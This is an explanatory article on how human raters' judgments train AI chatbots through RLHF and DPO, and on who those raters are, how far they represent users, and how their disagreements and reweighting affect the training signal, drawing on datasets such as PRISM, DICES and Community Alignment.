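# Representativeness and value pluralism in human feedback used to train AI systems

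## How human judgments are turned into a training signal

Companies that build AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly on human judgments. These chatbots run on language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. A model trained only to predict text imitates its sources, including their abuse and mistakes. Developers therefore add further stages of training. In some of these stages, people judge the model's outputs, for example by choosing the better of two answers or rating how harmful a reply is. The people whose judgments go into a dataset are called raters, and together they form its rater pool. The best-known way to train a model on their judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a second model is fitted to the human judgments and used to score outputs, and the language model is trained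 to produce outputs that score highly.

Far more people use an AI system than rate it, so it matters who the raters are. A rater pool is a representative sample of a specific population if it matches that population on specified characteristics. For example, a pool with the same mix of ages and sexes as adults in the United States represents them in age and sex. It may still differ from them in religion or politics, and it is not meant to represent adults in Nigeria.

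Even a perfectly representative pool of raters would disagree. Some of the disagreement comes from slips and ignorance, which more careful data collection would reduce. Value pluralism is the disagreement that would remain because people hold different values. Two raters can settle a disagreement about the safe dose of a medicine by looking it up, but they may still disagree about whether a chatbot should joke about religion however much they read on the subject. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, surveyed 95 papers on learning from human feedback and found it unclear how to collect and use such feedback without bias, especially where preferences and values are highly subjective.

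### Kinds of feedback

Most of the research concerns preference comparisons, in which a rater sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between language models and people in 75 countries. A participant asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the participant preferred the second answer. The training data include the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but not the reason for the choice, so this example doesn't show whether the participant preferred the answer for its accuracy, its caution or its length.

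Comparisons became standard because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes the usual rating scales, which have either five points with a tie in the middle or eight points with no tie. Many developers use these scales to let raters express strength of preference, then reduce each rating to a win or loss before training. Even when both responses are wrong, the comparison gives information about which is less wrong.

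Numerical ratings score one response at a time, for example from 1 to 5. Developers often convert these ratings into comparisons. UltraFeedback, a large dataset of AI-generated feedback, pairs the highest-rated response to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

Users of deployed systems also supply feedback, mostly by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two responses and asked which they prefer. Lambert notes that practice varies by application, with some companies training future models on these clicks and others using them only to compare models. At least one algorithm, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, can train on ratings of single responses, without comparisons. Because nobody recruits these users, the raters are whoever chooses to give feedback.

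People can also state beliefs and principles. A rater might say whether a claim is true, or whether most people in the community would find a joke offensive. Researchers at DeepMind asked raters whether a reply broke specific rules, such as a ban on offering financial advice. People can also write or choose the rules themselves. A person or model can apply such a principle to many responses, whereas a comparison directly concerns only one pair.

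### The steps of RLHF

Before people compare any answers, developers usually fine-tune the language model on example answers written by people, which teaches it to follow instructions in a reasonable style. RLHF starts from the fine-tuned model.

*Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) describes an early large project to collect human judgments. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour to compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers explained their own definition of a good summary, answered questions in a shared chat room and tracked how often the contractors agreed with them. Commercial developers now collect judgments through specialist vendors. According to Lambert, a smaller contract costs around $500,000 and may deliver weekly batches over six weeks, with more of the data discarded from the early batches. Developers want judgments on outputs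 from the current model or a close relative, because different models tend to produce different outputs, so they have to collect new judgments as the model changes.

An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns many people's judgments into one result. If several raters judge the same pair, someone must use such a rule to merge their answers. Majority vote is an explicit rule. A developer who collects only one judgment per pair still aggregates implicitly, because the next step pools all the raters' choices into a single set of scores.

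**The reward model.** The developers take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and replace it with one that produces a single number. The result is the reward model, which can give any response a score. To fit the scores to the comparisons they need an assumption linking the two, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, from a statistics paper of 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

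$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the first response scores one point higher than the second, the predicted probability that a rater chooses it is $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, or 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Because the predictions depend only on gaps, adding ten points to every response's score changes none of them, so a score has no meaning on its own.

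Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a loss of $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. When the two scores differ by one, choosing the higher-scored option adds a loss of 0.31 and choosing the lower-scored option adds 1.31, so unexpected choices change the scores more. The formula has no term for who is judging. Liu and colleagues state the assumption behind this, which is that all raters share one underlying preference mechanism.

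**Optimization.** The model under training is now called the policy, and mathematically it is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (for years most often Proximal Policy Optimization) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

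The expectation is the average score of the policy's responses. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the policy's responses, of the log of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. The constant $\tau$ sets how strong the penalty is.

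Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and it is fitted to a small set of comparisons over a narrow range of outputs. A policy optimized hard enough against the score will produce responses unlike any the raters saw, and the score for those responses can be badly wrong. OpenAI tested this by training policies with weaker and weaker penalties and asking contractors to judge the resulting summaries. Quality improved at first, but past some point the summaries got worse as the score kept rising.

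The method was still a large advance. A model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) trained on human feedback outperformed one with 12 billion trained only to imitate human-written summaries. But the training also passed on the raters' tastes. The contractors tended to like longer summaries, and the model settled at the longest length the researchers allowed. Contractors preferred the summaries of a second model trained on human feedback, with 6.7 billion parameters, to the human-written ones 70% of the time, and 65% after a correction for length, so length explains less than half of the gain. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) had reported a starker case. The researchers had asked raters only to make sure that summaries were accurate, the raters favored sentences copied whole from the source, and the model learned to copy.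 OpenAI saw this as a mismatch, but the training could also be said to have worked perfectly, since the model learned the preferences of the people who supplied the data.

### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on comparisons directly. It rests on a piece of algebra that Liu and colleagues set out. For any reward function, the policy that best solves the penalized objective above is

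$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau},$$

where $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula gives a feel for the drift penalty. Take two responses that the starting model produces equally often, one scoring a point higher than the other. With $\tau = 1$ the optimal policy produces the better one $e \approx 2.7$ times as often, which is again a split of 73 to 27. With $\tau = 0.1$ the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the lower-scoring response has all but vanished.

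Solving the same equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Bradley-Terry needs nothing except that difference. Developers can therefore put the policy's own log-ratios where the score gap used to stand:

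$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

with $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser. They then adjust the policy until the raters' recorded choices are as probable as possible. There is no separate reward model to fit and no need to keep sampling new responses during training, which makes DPO a good deal simpler to run. Which method does better depends on the case: Liu and colleagues favor an explicit reward model when data are scarce or the preference formula may be wrong. For the question of whose judgments count, little changes. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, and with it the single scale of better and worse for everyone in the pool.

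### The place of human feedback in 2026

Developers now use other training signals alongside human comparisons. In mathematics and programming, they often use automatically checkable rewards, where a program compares the answer with a known solution, or runs the code, and returns a 1 or a 0. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites DeepSeek-R1 as one of the strong reasoning models trained this way. Liu and colleagues regard checkable rewards as a complement to RLHF, since no program can verify tone or helpfulness. Even where a checker exists, someone has to decide what it should reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that developers may also want to reward style, consistency or the length of an answer, and that a correctness check doesn't determine how much each should count.

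AI-generated feedback replaces the human rater with a language model. The best-known version, Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses a list of written principles. The model first criticizes and revises its own answers using those principles, and the developers fine-tune it on the revisions. It then produces pairs of answers, an AI judge picks the better one in each pair, and training continues much as in RLHF. In the studies that Liu and colleagues review, AI feedback can match human feedback on summarization and dialogue at far lower cost. However, the judge's biases pass into the trained model, and many developers keep some human supervision as a check.

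Rubrics are a newer method related to written principles. A rubric splits the quality of a response into explicit criteria, an AI judge checks each one, and the developer combines the results into a single reward. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preference comparisons as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check is available. Some studies report better results from rubrics in instruction following, medicine and science. The two methods have been hard to compare fairly in expert fields because researchers lacked rubrics and preference comparisons from the same experts on the same tasks.

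Even if a company replaces all its human raters with AI judges or rubrics, the question of whose judgment counts remains. The training signal still reflects the values of the people who write the principles and criteria, as well as those in the human text from which the AI judge learned what words like "harmful" mean.

It is hard to tell from outside how much of the work human raters still do at the leading companies. Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) looked at disclosure more broadly, scoring 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Twelve of the questions cover how a company acquires its training data, including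 its instructions to human workers and where those workers live. The average score on these twelve was 31%, with Google at 33%, Anthropic at 25% and OpenAI at 8%.

Those scores describe the flagship models of 2025 and apply to all training data, not just preference data. IBM got all twelve points, so disclosure is at least possible. But the index covers workers' location, pay and protections, not their age, religion or politics, so a company could get a perfect score without anyone learning whether its raters resemble its users.

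### Three roles for raters

Even a full published profile of a company's raters would not settle whether an unrepresentative pool is a defect, because that depends on what the raters are there to do. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Coyne (2026) argues that developers rarely say what the raters' role is, and distinguishes three roles.

In the role of extension, raters stand in for the designers, who can't judge hundreds of thousands of responses themselves. A rater should answer as the designers would, and a designer who disagrees can overrule the answer. OpenAI's researchers used raters this way for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject candidate raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

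When raters' judgments serve as evidence, the raters know something the designers don't, either about the world, such as whether a medical answer is correct, or about a community, such as whether its members find a word offensive. Designers who ignore good evidence act irrationally. Coyne puts Anthropic's early assistant in this category because its researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, did not filter them by agreement, and hoped for the wisdom of the crowd.

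Raters with authority give the designers a reason to act because of who the raters are, whether or not their answer is correct. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. A lone contractor lacks this authority, but a group might acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the designers have agreed to be bound by its judgments.

Each role calls for a different method of data collection. The checks in the table below use two common methods: comparing raters' answers with "gold" labels that the designers wrote, and measuring how much raters agree with one another.

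| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the work | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | Gold labels, or agreement among raters | Noise; the majority answer is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement among raters | Mostly error; the majority answer is defensible |
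| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or unusually good observers of the community | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither kind of check fits | The finding itself; keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither kind of check fits | A conflict to settle fairly, by majority rule or with weight for minorities |

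When 60 of 100 raters call a response unacceptable and 40 see no problem, the meaning of the split depends on the raters' role. If they are extending the designers' judgment, either the 40 have misread the guidelines or the guidelines are vague, and the developers can record "unacceptable". If the question is factual, the Condorcet jury theorem supports going with the majority. When each of 101 raters is right 60% of the time, independently of the rest, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If the aim is to learn what a community thinks, the answer is "60%", and recording only the majority's label discards that finding. If the raters hold authority over the decision, the split is the result of a vote, and the developers owe the 40 some explanation of why it binds them.

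Of the three roles, authority is the easiest to dispute, because raters work for the designers, who choose the questions and the aggregation rule. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies that can then supervise them, and that designers could likewise start a process and let it run independently. This shows that raters could have authority over designers, but not that any do. A vendor's workforce is not a random sample of any public, and under Coyne's conditions even a properly random panel is only advisory if the company keeps a veto.

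The roles also combine badly. Authority depends on raters being independent of the designers, so a developer who removes raters for disagreeing with the designers destroys it. Coyne allows that raters can provide evidence and have authority at the same time, roughly as a jury does. A jury's verdict counts both because it tends to be right and because of how the court chose the jurors. Published projects often leave the role unclear. InstructGPT's raters had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but their instructions didn't specify whose standard to use, so one rater may have guessed at company policy while another followed their own conscience. Coyne suggests that this confusion partly explains why raters so often disagree. That is a plausible conjecture, and Coyne asks for experiments on how instructions affect answers. It is worse when a company presents its raters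 as independent experts or as the public's representatives while steering them closely, because some of the responsibility for harmful outputs then seems to pass to the raters, although the company kept control.

Coyne would choose the raters' role according to the question. A chatbot's tone can be the company's own business, so extension is the natural role. Whether a dosage is correct calls for evidence about facts, and whether song lyrics are offensive calls for evidence about a community. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard could make the raters right or wrong, evidence is the wrong role, which leaves extension or authority. Coyne recommends authority for political controversies. Value pluralism matters here because a company that lets its designers decide such questions is imposing one side's values on users who hold the other. Coyne proposes collecting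 data separately for each quality, but someone must still decide how much weight each quality gets when they conflict.

### Representative, diverse or expert

People who call for "more representative" raters often conflate three kinds of rater pool. A proportional pool has the same makeup as the population. A diverse pool includes a wide range of relevant differences, whatever their share of the population. An expert pool is made up of people who know the subject.

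Suppose a religious minority makes up 2% of a country, and all its members would recognize a response as a slur while nobody else would notice anything wrong. A proportional pool of 100 raters would include about two members of this minority. Its ratings would correctly show that 2% of the country finds the response offensive, and a developer who goes by the majority would let the response through. A diverse pool of the same size might include 20 members. It is much more likely to reveal the harm, and someone in it may be able to explain it, but its raw figure of 20% is too high as an estimate of national opinion. The developer can correct the estimate by giving each minority rater less weight, but reweighting can't help if the pool has no minority raters.

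The right pool of raters depends on their role. Coyne asks for proportional representation when raters are used to estimate what a community thinks, or when their judgments are claimed to carry authority. Diversity matters more for discovering harms, on the argument that people in a particular situation can often foresee harms that outsiders miss. Authority may also require some diversity, if small groups ought to have influence beyond their numbers. Questions about dosage should go to pharmacists, and matching those pharmacists to the census would add little. In the extension role, the complaint that raters resemble the designers is misplaced, because the role requires that resemblance. Critics of such a pool have to argue that extension was the wrong role for the question.

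Proportional representation also leaves open which population to represent. A company's paying customers, the residents of the country where it operates and the people its system affects are different groups. For example, someone whose job application is screened by an AI system may never have used a chatbot. In 2020, OpenAI researchers wrote that their method could not determine what a model should do, and that where people disagree about this, developers should include members of the groups the technology will affect, both to define good behavior and to work as raters. Two years later, the InstructGPT researchers selected raters partly for agreement with the researchers' own judgments.

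## Who the raters are and how much they disagree

### InstructGPT's contractors

OpenAI published an unusually full description of the raters behind InstructGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. It wanted a team that could recognize offensive material about many groups, but for legal reasons it could not hire by demographic group. Instead, the researchers asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging, and considered their answers alongside their test results.

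Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. About three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly 90% had a university degree. The largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. The sample is tiny (22% is about four people), and roughly half of the pool did not answer. OpenAI had surveyed 21 of the raters on its summarization project two years earlier, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes them as more likely to be White and American, so the make-up of one company's pool can change considerably between projects.

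Any two InstructGPT contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, well above the 50% expected if they had chosen between two answers at random. Very different patterns of disagreement could produce this figure. Two contractors would agree that often if the group split 84 to 16 on every comparison ($0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$), in which case every comparison would have a clear majority view, with some dissent or carelessness around it. They would also agree that often if the group were unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, which would leave more than half of the comparisons with no majority view. Because of cost, OpenAI had a single contractor judge most comparisons, so most of its data can't be used to distinguish these patterns.

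The contractors' preferences were also only part of what the model learned. The researchers wrote the instructions, and most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, whom it had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. About 96% of the data was in English. The researchers acknowledged that the contractors did not represent everyone who would use the model or be affected by it.

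### The paid workforce in 2025 and 2026

AI companies now also pay large numbers of professionals for their judgment. In October 2026, recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and platforms such as Mercor were placing doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI labs. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, the Chinese news site iFeng (凤凰网) reported in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") (2026). Mercor's customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic.

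The same article traces the demand to rubrics, which companies pay professionals to write for work such as financial analyses and advertisements. One of them, a former freelance journalist whom the article calls Katya, joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria. Nobody told her whose model she was helping to train. On her next project she assessed chatbots' conversations with real users, many of whom seemed to be Malaysians and Vietnamese practicing English. Part of her job was to judge whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate. Experience as a writer is a weaker guide to what a learner in Vietnam would find polite than it is to grammar.

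The best figures on this workforce in the US come from a survey by Oxford Economics (2025), which Scale AI hosts on its website. Of the raters and other data workers who responded, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, double the share in the US workforce. They were only slightly younger than other workers, with 65% under 44, against 57% nationally. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people who do this work outside their full-time jobs, and graduates with advanced degrees who can't find other work. The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15, and found that "complex webs of contractors" employ them.

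Hiring experts makes sense for questions where Coyne would treat raters' answers as evidence about facts. But it also makes the pool of raters less like the public. The figures above don't cover raters' religion or politics, which matter most on contested questions.

### Datasets that record who rated what

Outsiders can rarely study a company's own pool of raters, so much of the evidence on disagreement comes from datasets that researchers built to study it. These datasets link each judgment to an anonymous rater and some facts about that person.

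The earlier example about South Africa's president comes from the PRISM dataset. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person first answered a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI model should behave. The researchers then asked each participant to have six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something important to the participant, and two about something that people in their community would disagree on. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

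Only the British and American samples in PRISM were designed to match a census. Each had 300 people, matched on age, gender and ethnicity, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses the data. The researchers found that even these samples were somewhat skewed compared with recent census figures. They ran 33 smaller studies for other countries, balancing men and women where they could. All participants spoke English, and the sample as a whole leans White, Western and educated.

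Participants' backgrounds had some influence on what they talked about. Kirk and colleagues tested many possible effects, such as whether women raise a topic more often than men, and 11% were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance alone. Older people, for example, talked more about elections and travel. But people from different backgrounds also asked many of the same questions. One cluster of near-identical prompts about whether God exists included prompts from seven religious and seven non-religious people. People who asked the same thing still differed in which answers they preferred.

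Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of models depended on whose ratings they counted. One Llama model fell seven places when they counted only participants in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places when they counted only those in Africa. Some of this movement is probably chance, since rankings from random groups of 100 participants were also noisy. The researchers then simulated panels that each chose one model for everybody. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that suited people badly, and all-male panels did worse for the US sample as a whole than mixed panels of the same size. Panels of 100 White Americans seemed to produce higher average satisfaction than representative panels, while leaving non-White participants worse off. Even the best model for the US sample was a participant's top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared among the opening answers.

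PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so few of them judged the same text. DICES, a dataset from Google, has the opposite design. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked 123 people in the United States to rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers aimed for equal numbers in twelve combinations of age group and ethnicity, which makes this a diverse pool and not a proportional one. They then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 ratings per conversation, where most projects collect three to five. (A second part of DICES covers 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 raters each from India and the United States.)

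When only a few raters judge each conversation, they often miss the majority view. If 40% of a large population would call a conversation unsafe, a majority of a random panel of three will call it unsafe about 35% of the time, and a majority of a panel of five about 32%. With 104 raters, the chance is under 2%.

Google's in-house safety experts, who write the company's rating guidelines, also labeled the 350 conversations and disagreed with the majority of the raters on 34% of them. The experts judged 30% of the conversations unsafe when most raters thought them safe, and the reverse happened in 4%. The raters missed many violations if their job is to apply company policy, but if their job is to show what the public finds unsafe, the experts' labels are the ones that need correcting. Results by ethnic group were less clear, with Latine raters agreeing with one another most on one measure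 and White raters on two others. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from careless ratings and badly designed questions.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset addresses a different problem, which is that raters can only choose among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want comfort that draws on their faith. If none of the answers mentions faith, the comparison can't record that preference, whoever the rater is.

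To find out how common this is, the researchers had the polling company YouGov survey nationally representative samples, 15,000 people in total, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests. Three of the answers covered a range of values, such as from traditional and religious to secular and rational, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model. People's choices varied widely in all five countries. The researchers also gave the requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all of them leaned toward secular values and individual self-expression, and their positions matched only 41% of the participants' scores. Sets of four answers sampled from one model included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average.

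Part of the variation among people is probably noise, because each person's position on a scale rests on only about seven choices. The main analysis also leaves out the cases where someone chose the ordinary Llama answer. Neither limitation changes the finding that the models' answers were very similar. Asking one model for four answers "that represent diverse values" helped, raising the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%.

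They used this method to collect Community Alignment from 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. The table compares it with the other datasets and with HH-RLHF, the comparisons Anthropic released from its early assistant.

| Dataset | Raters | Judgments | Raters per prompt or conversation | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 | 169,352 comparisons, with no record of who made each | 1 | None |
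| PRISM | 1,500 | 68,371 rated responses | 1 | Age, gender and ethnicity, in the UK and US only |
| DICES (350 conversations) | 104 after filtering | 36,400 overall safety ratings | 104 | Similar numbers by age group and ethnicity, US only |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them not in English | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts | Age, gender and ethnicity, for a subset of 2,215 raters |

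Zhang and colleagues avoid calling their balanced subset representative because, unlike the YouGov samples, it does not match the population on education or region. They paid raters between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education, while PRISM paid £9 an hour.

### What raters reward

These datasets record which answer won but mostly not why. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for finding the reasons without guessing them in advance. The method first turns each answer into a list of numbers that captures its meaning, then subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks data down into a few recurring components, describes each difference using about four of 32 features. A language model then writes a short description of each feature based on examples, such as "uses emojis".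 Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant. Predictions of raters' choices from these features alone achieved about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

They applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. On LMArena, a public website where visitors ask a question, compare two models' answers and vote, refusing the request had the largest effect, lowering an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. The refused requests were often for toxic content, and the winning answer often supplied it. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. Jokes helped an answer on LMArena and on the discussion site Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Many developers mix such datasets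 and so train on contradictory preferences.

LMArena's visitors and Anthropic's crowdworkers judged different prompts under different instructions, and LMArena's visitors vote on refusals of their own requests. Their choices therefore don't show that the two groups hold different values. Values are also hard to infer from choices in Community Alignment, where answers that emphasized environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political center or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. The raters were probably objecting to the digression, but a reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalize the topic itself.

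### Where the disagreement comes from

Raters also often disagree about answers to everyday requests. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people judged each pair of answers. They counted a pair as diverging if raters favored different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's original public release had left out the pairs with high disagreement, so it understated how much raters disagreed.

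The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and noted the likely causes, allowing more than one per pair.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Whether to refuse on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
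| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |

One of the ambiguous prompts told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One answer described the program, and the other printed a command prompt as the server would. Both readings are reasonable, and asking the user would settle which one they meant. The percentages are rough because they rest on the researchers' guesses about other people's reasons. When three of the researchers independently labeled 50 new examples from each dataset, their agreement was moderate, at just under 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

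Most of these disagreements are about taste or stem from missing context, and few involve the conflicts of values that make pluralism hard. This is partly because of the prompts. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, only about 1% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model asked for a moral judgment, and about 8% asked for opinions. People rating everyday requests will mostly disagree about style, whereas PRISM was designed to elicit controversy and contains more of it.

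How much of the disagreement follows demographic lines depends on the question and on how researchers draw the groups, but the available evidence suggests that individuals within a group differ a great deal. Movva and colleagues found that the most divisive feature in Community Alignment was the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. Most raters disliked paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred them. The researchers also found preferences that varied with country, gender or politics.

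Even a large gap between groups can leave most of the variation within them. Suppose that group 1 makes up 40% of the population and group 2 the other 60%, and that 30% of group 1 and 70% of group 2 would call a certain reply harmful. Two random members of the same group will disagree 42% of the time ($2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7$), and two people from different groups 58% of the time. The difference between the groups accounts for only about 15% of the variance in people's answers. A rater's group therefore predicts their answer only moderately well. The groups still matter, because their relative sizes determine which answer the majority gives.

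### Quotas and reweighting

Recruiting by quota means filling a fixed number of places from each group. This gives each group its proper share of the pool, but it doesn't ensure that the people recruited are typical of their group. It also does little to resolve disagreements over length or format, where a developer would learn more by asking each user what they prefer. On contested topics, quotas work best when based on traits that predict people's answers. For a question about blasphemy, religion is likely to matter more than age.

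Even a carefully balanced pool can have too few raters from some groups to compare them reliably. DICES has 23 Black raters after filtering. If about half of them call a conversation unsafe, the margin of error is around 20 percentage points either way, too wide to detect most differences from other groups on a single conversation. Quotas also depend on people describing themselves truthfully. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, reported that they frequently lie on demographic questions, according to *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023).

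A developer who already has an unbalanced pool can reweight it. Take the two groups above, and suppose that a pool of 100 raters has 80 people from group 1 and 20 from group 2. The share of the pool that calls the reply harmful is

$$0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.38,$$

so the majority label is "not harmful". In the population, the share is

$$0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.54,$$

and the majority label is "harmful". To correct the pool, the developer gives each rater a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. That is $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$ for group 1 and $0.6/0.2 = 3$ for group 2. The weighted share is then 54%. In training a reward model, the developer could apply the same weights to each rater's contribution to the loss.

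The correction makes the estimate less precise, because much of the result now depends on 20 people. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted raters who would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{(80 \times 0.5 + 20 \times 3)^2}{80 \times 0.5^2 + 20 \times 3^2} = \frac{10{,}000}{200} = 50.$$

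The developer paid 100 raters, but the weighted estimate is only as precise as one from 50. Its margin of error is about 13 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 67%, and the developer can't be confident that a majority finds the reply harmful. The unweighted estimate of 38% has a smaller margin, about 9 points, but its range doesn't include the true figure of 54%. Recruiting 40 people from group 1 and 60 from group 2 would have given an estimate centered on the true figure, with the smaller margin.

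Weighting can't help if a group is missing altogether, as in the earlier example of the religious minority. Course material from AAPOR (2026), the American association of survey researchers, treats missing raters as equivalent to a survey leaving out part of the population. All PRISM participants speak English, and Community Alignment has no raters from Africa. A developer can assume that the missing people would answer like some group in the pool, but can't use the data to check.

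Reweighting also fails when the raters differ from other members of their own group. Suppose only 50% of the 20 raters from group 2 call the reply harmful, compared with 70% of the whole group. The weighted estimate is then $0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.42$, and the majority label is wrong again, even though the weights match the population exactly. Paid raters could easily differ from the rest of their group, since they have the time, equipment and inclination to do the work. The professional workforce is even more selective. A pool of doctors and lawyers could match the census on age, sex and ethnicity but would still leave out people in every other occupation.

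## Whether ratings record real preferences

Quotas and weights correct for who is in a rater pool, but using them assumes that each rating reflects an opinion the rater actually holds. Survey researchers have had reason to doubt this assumption since the 1960s.

### Answers without opinions

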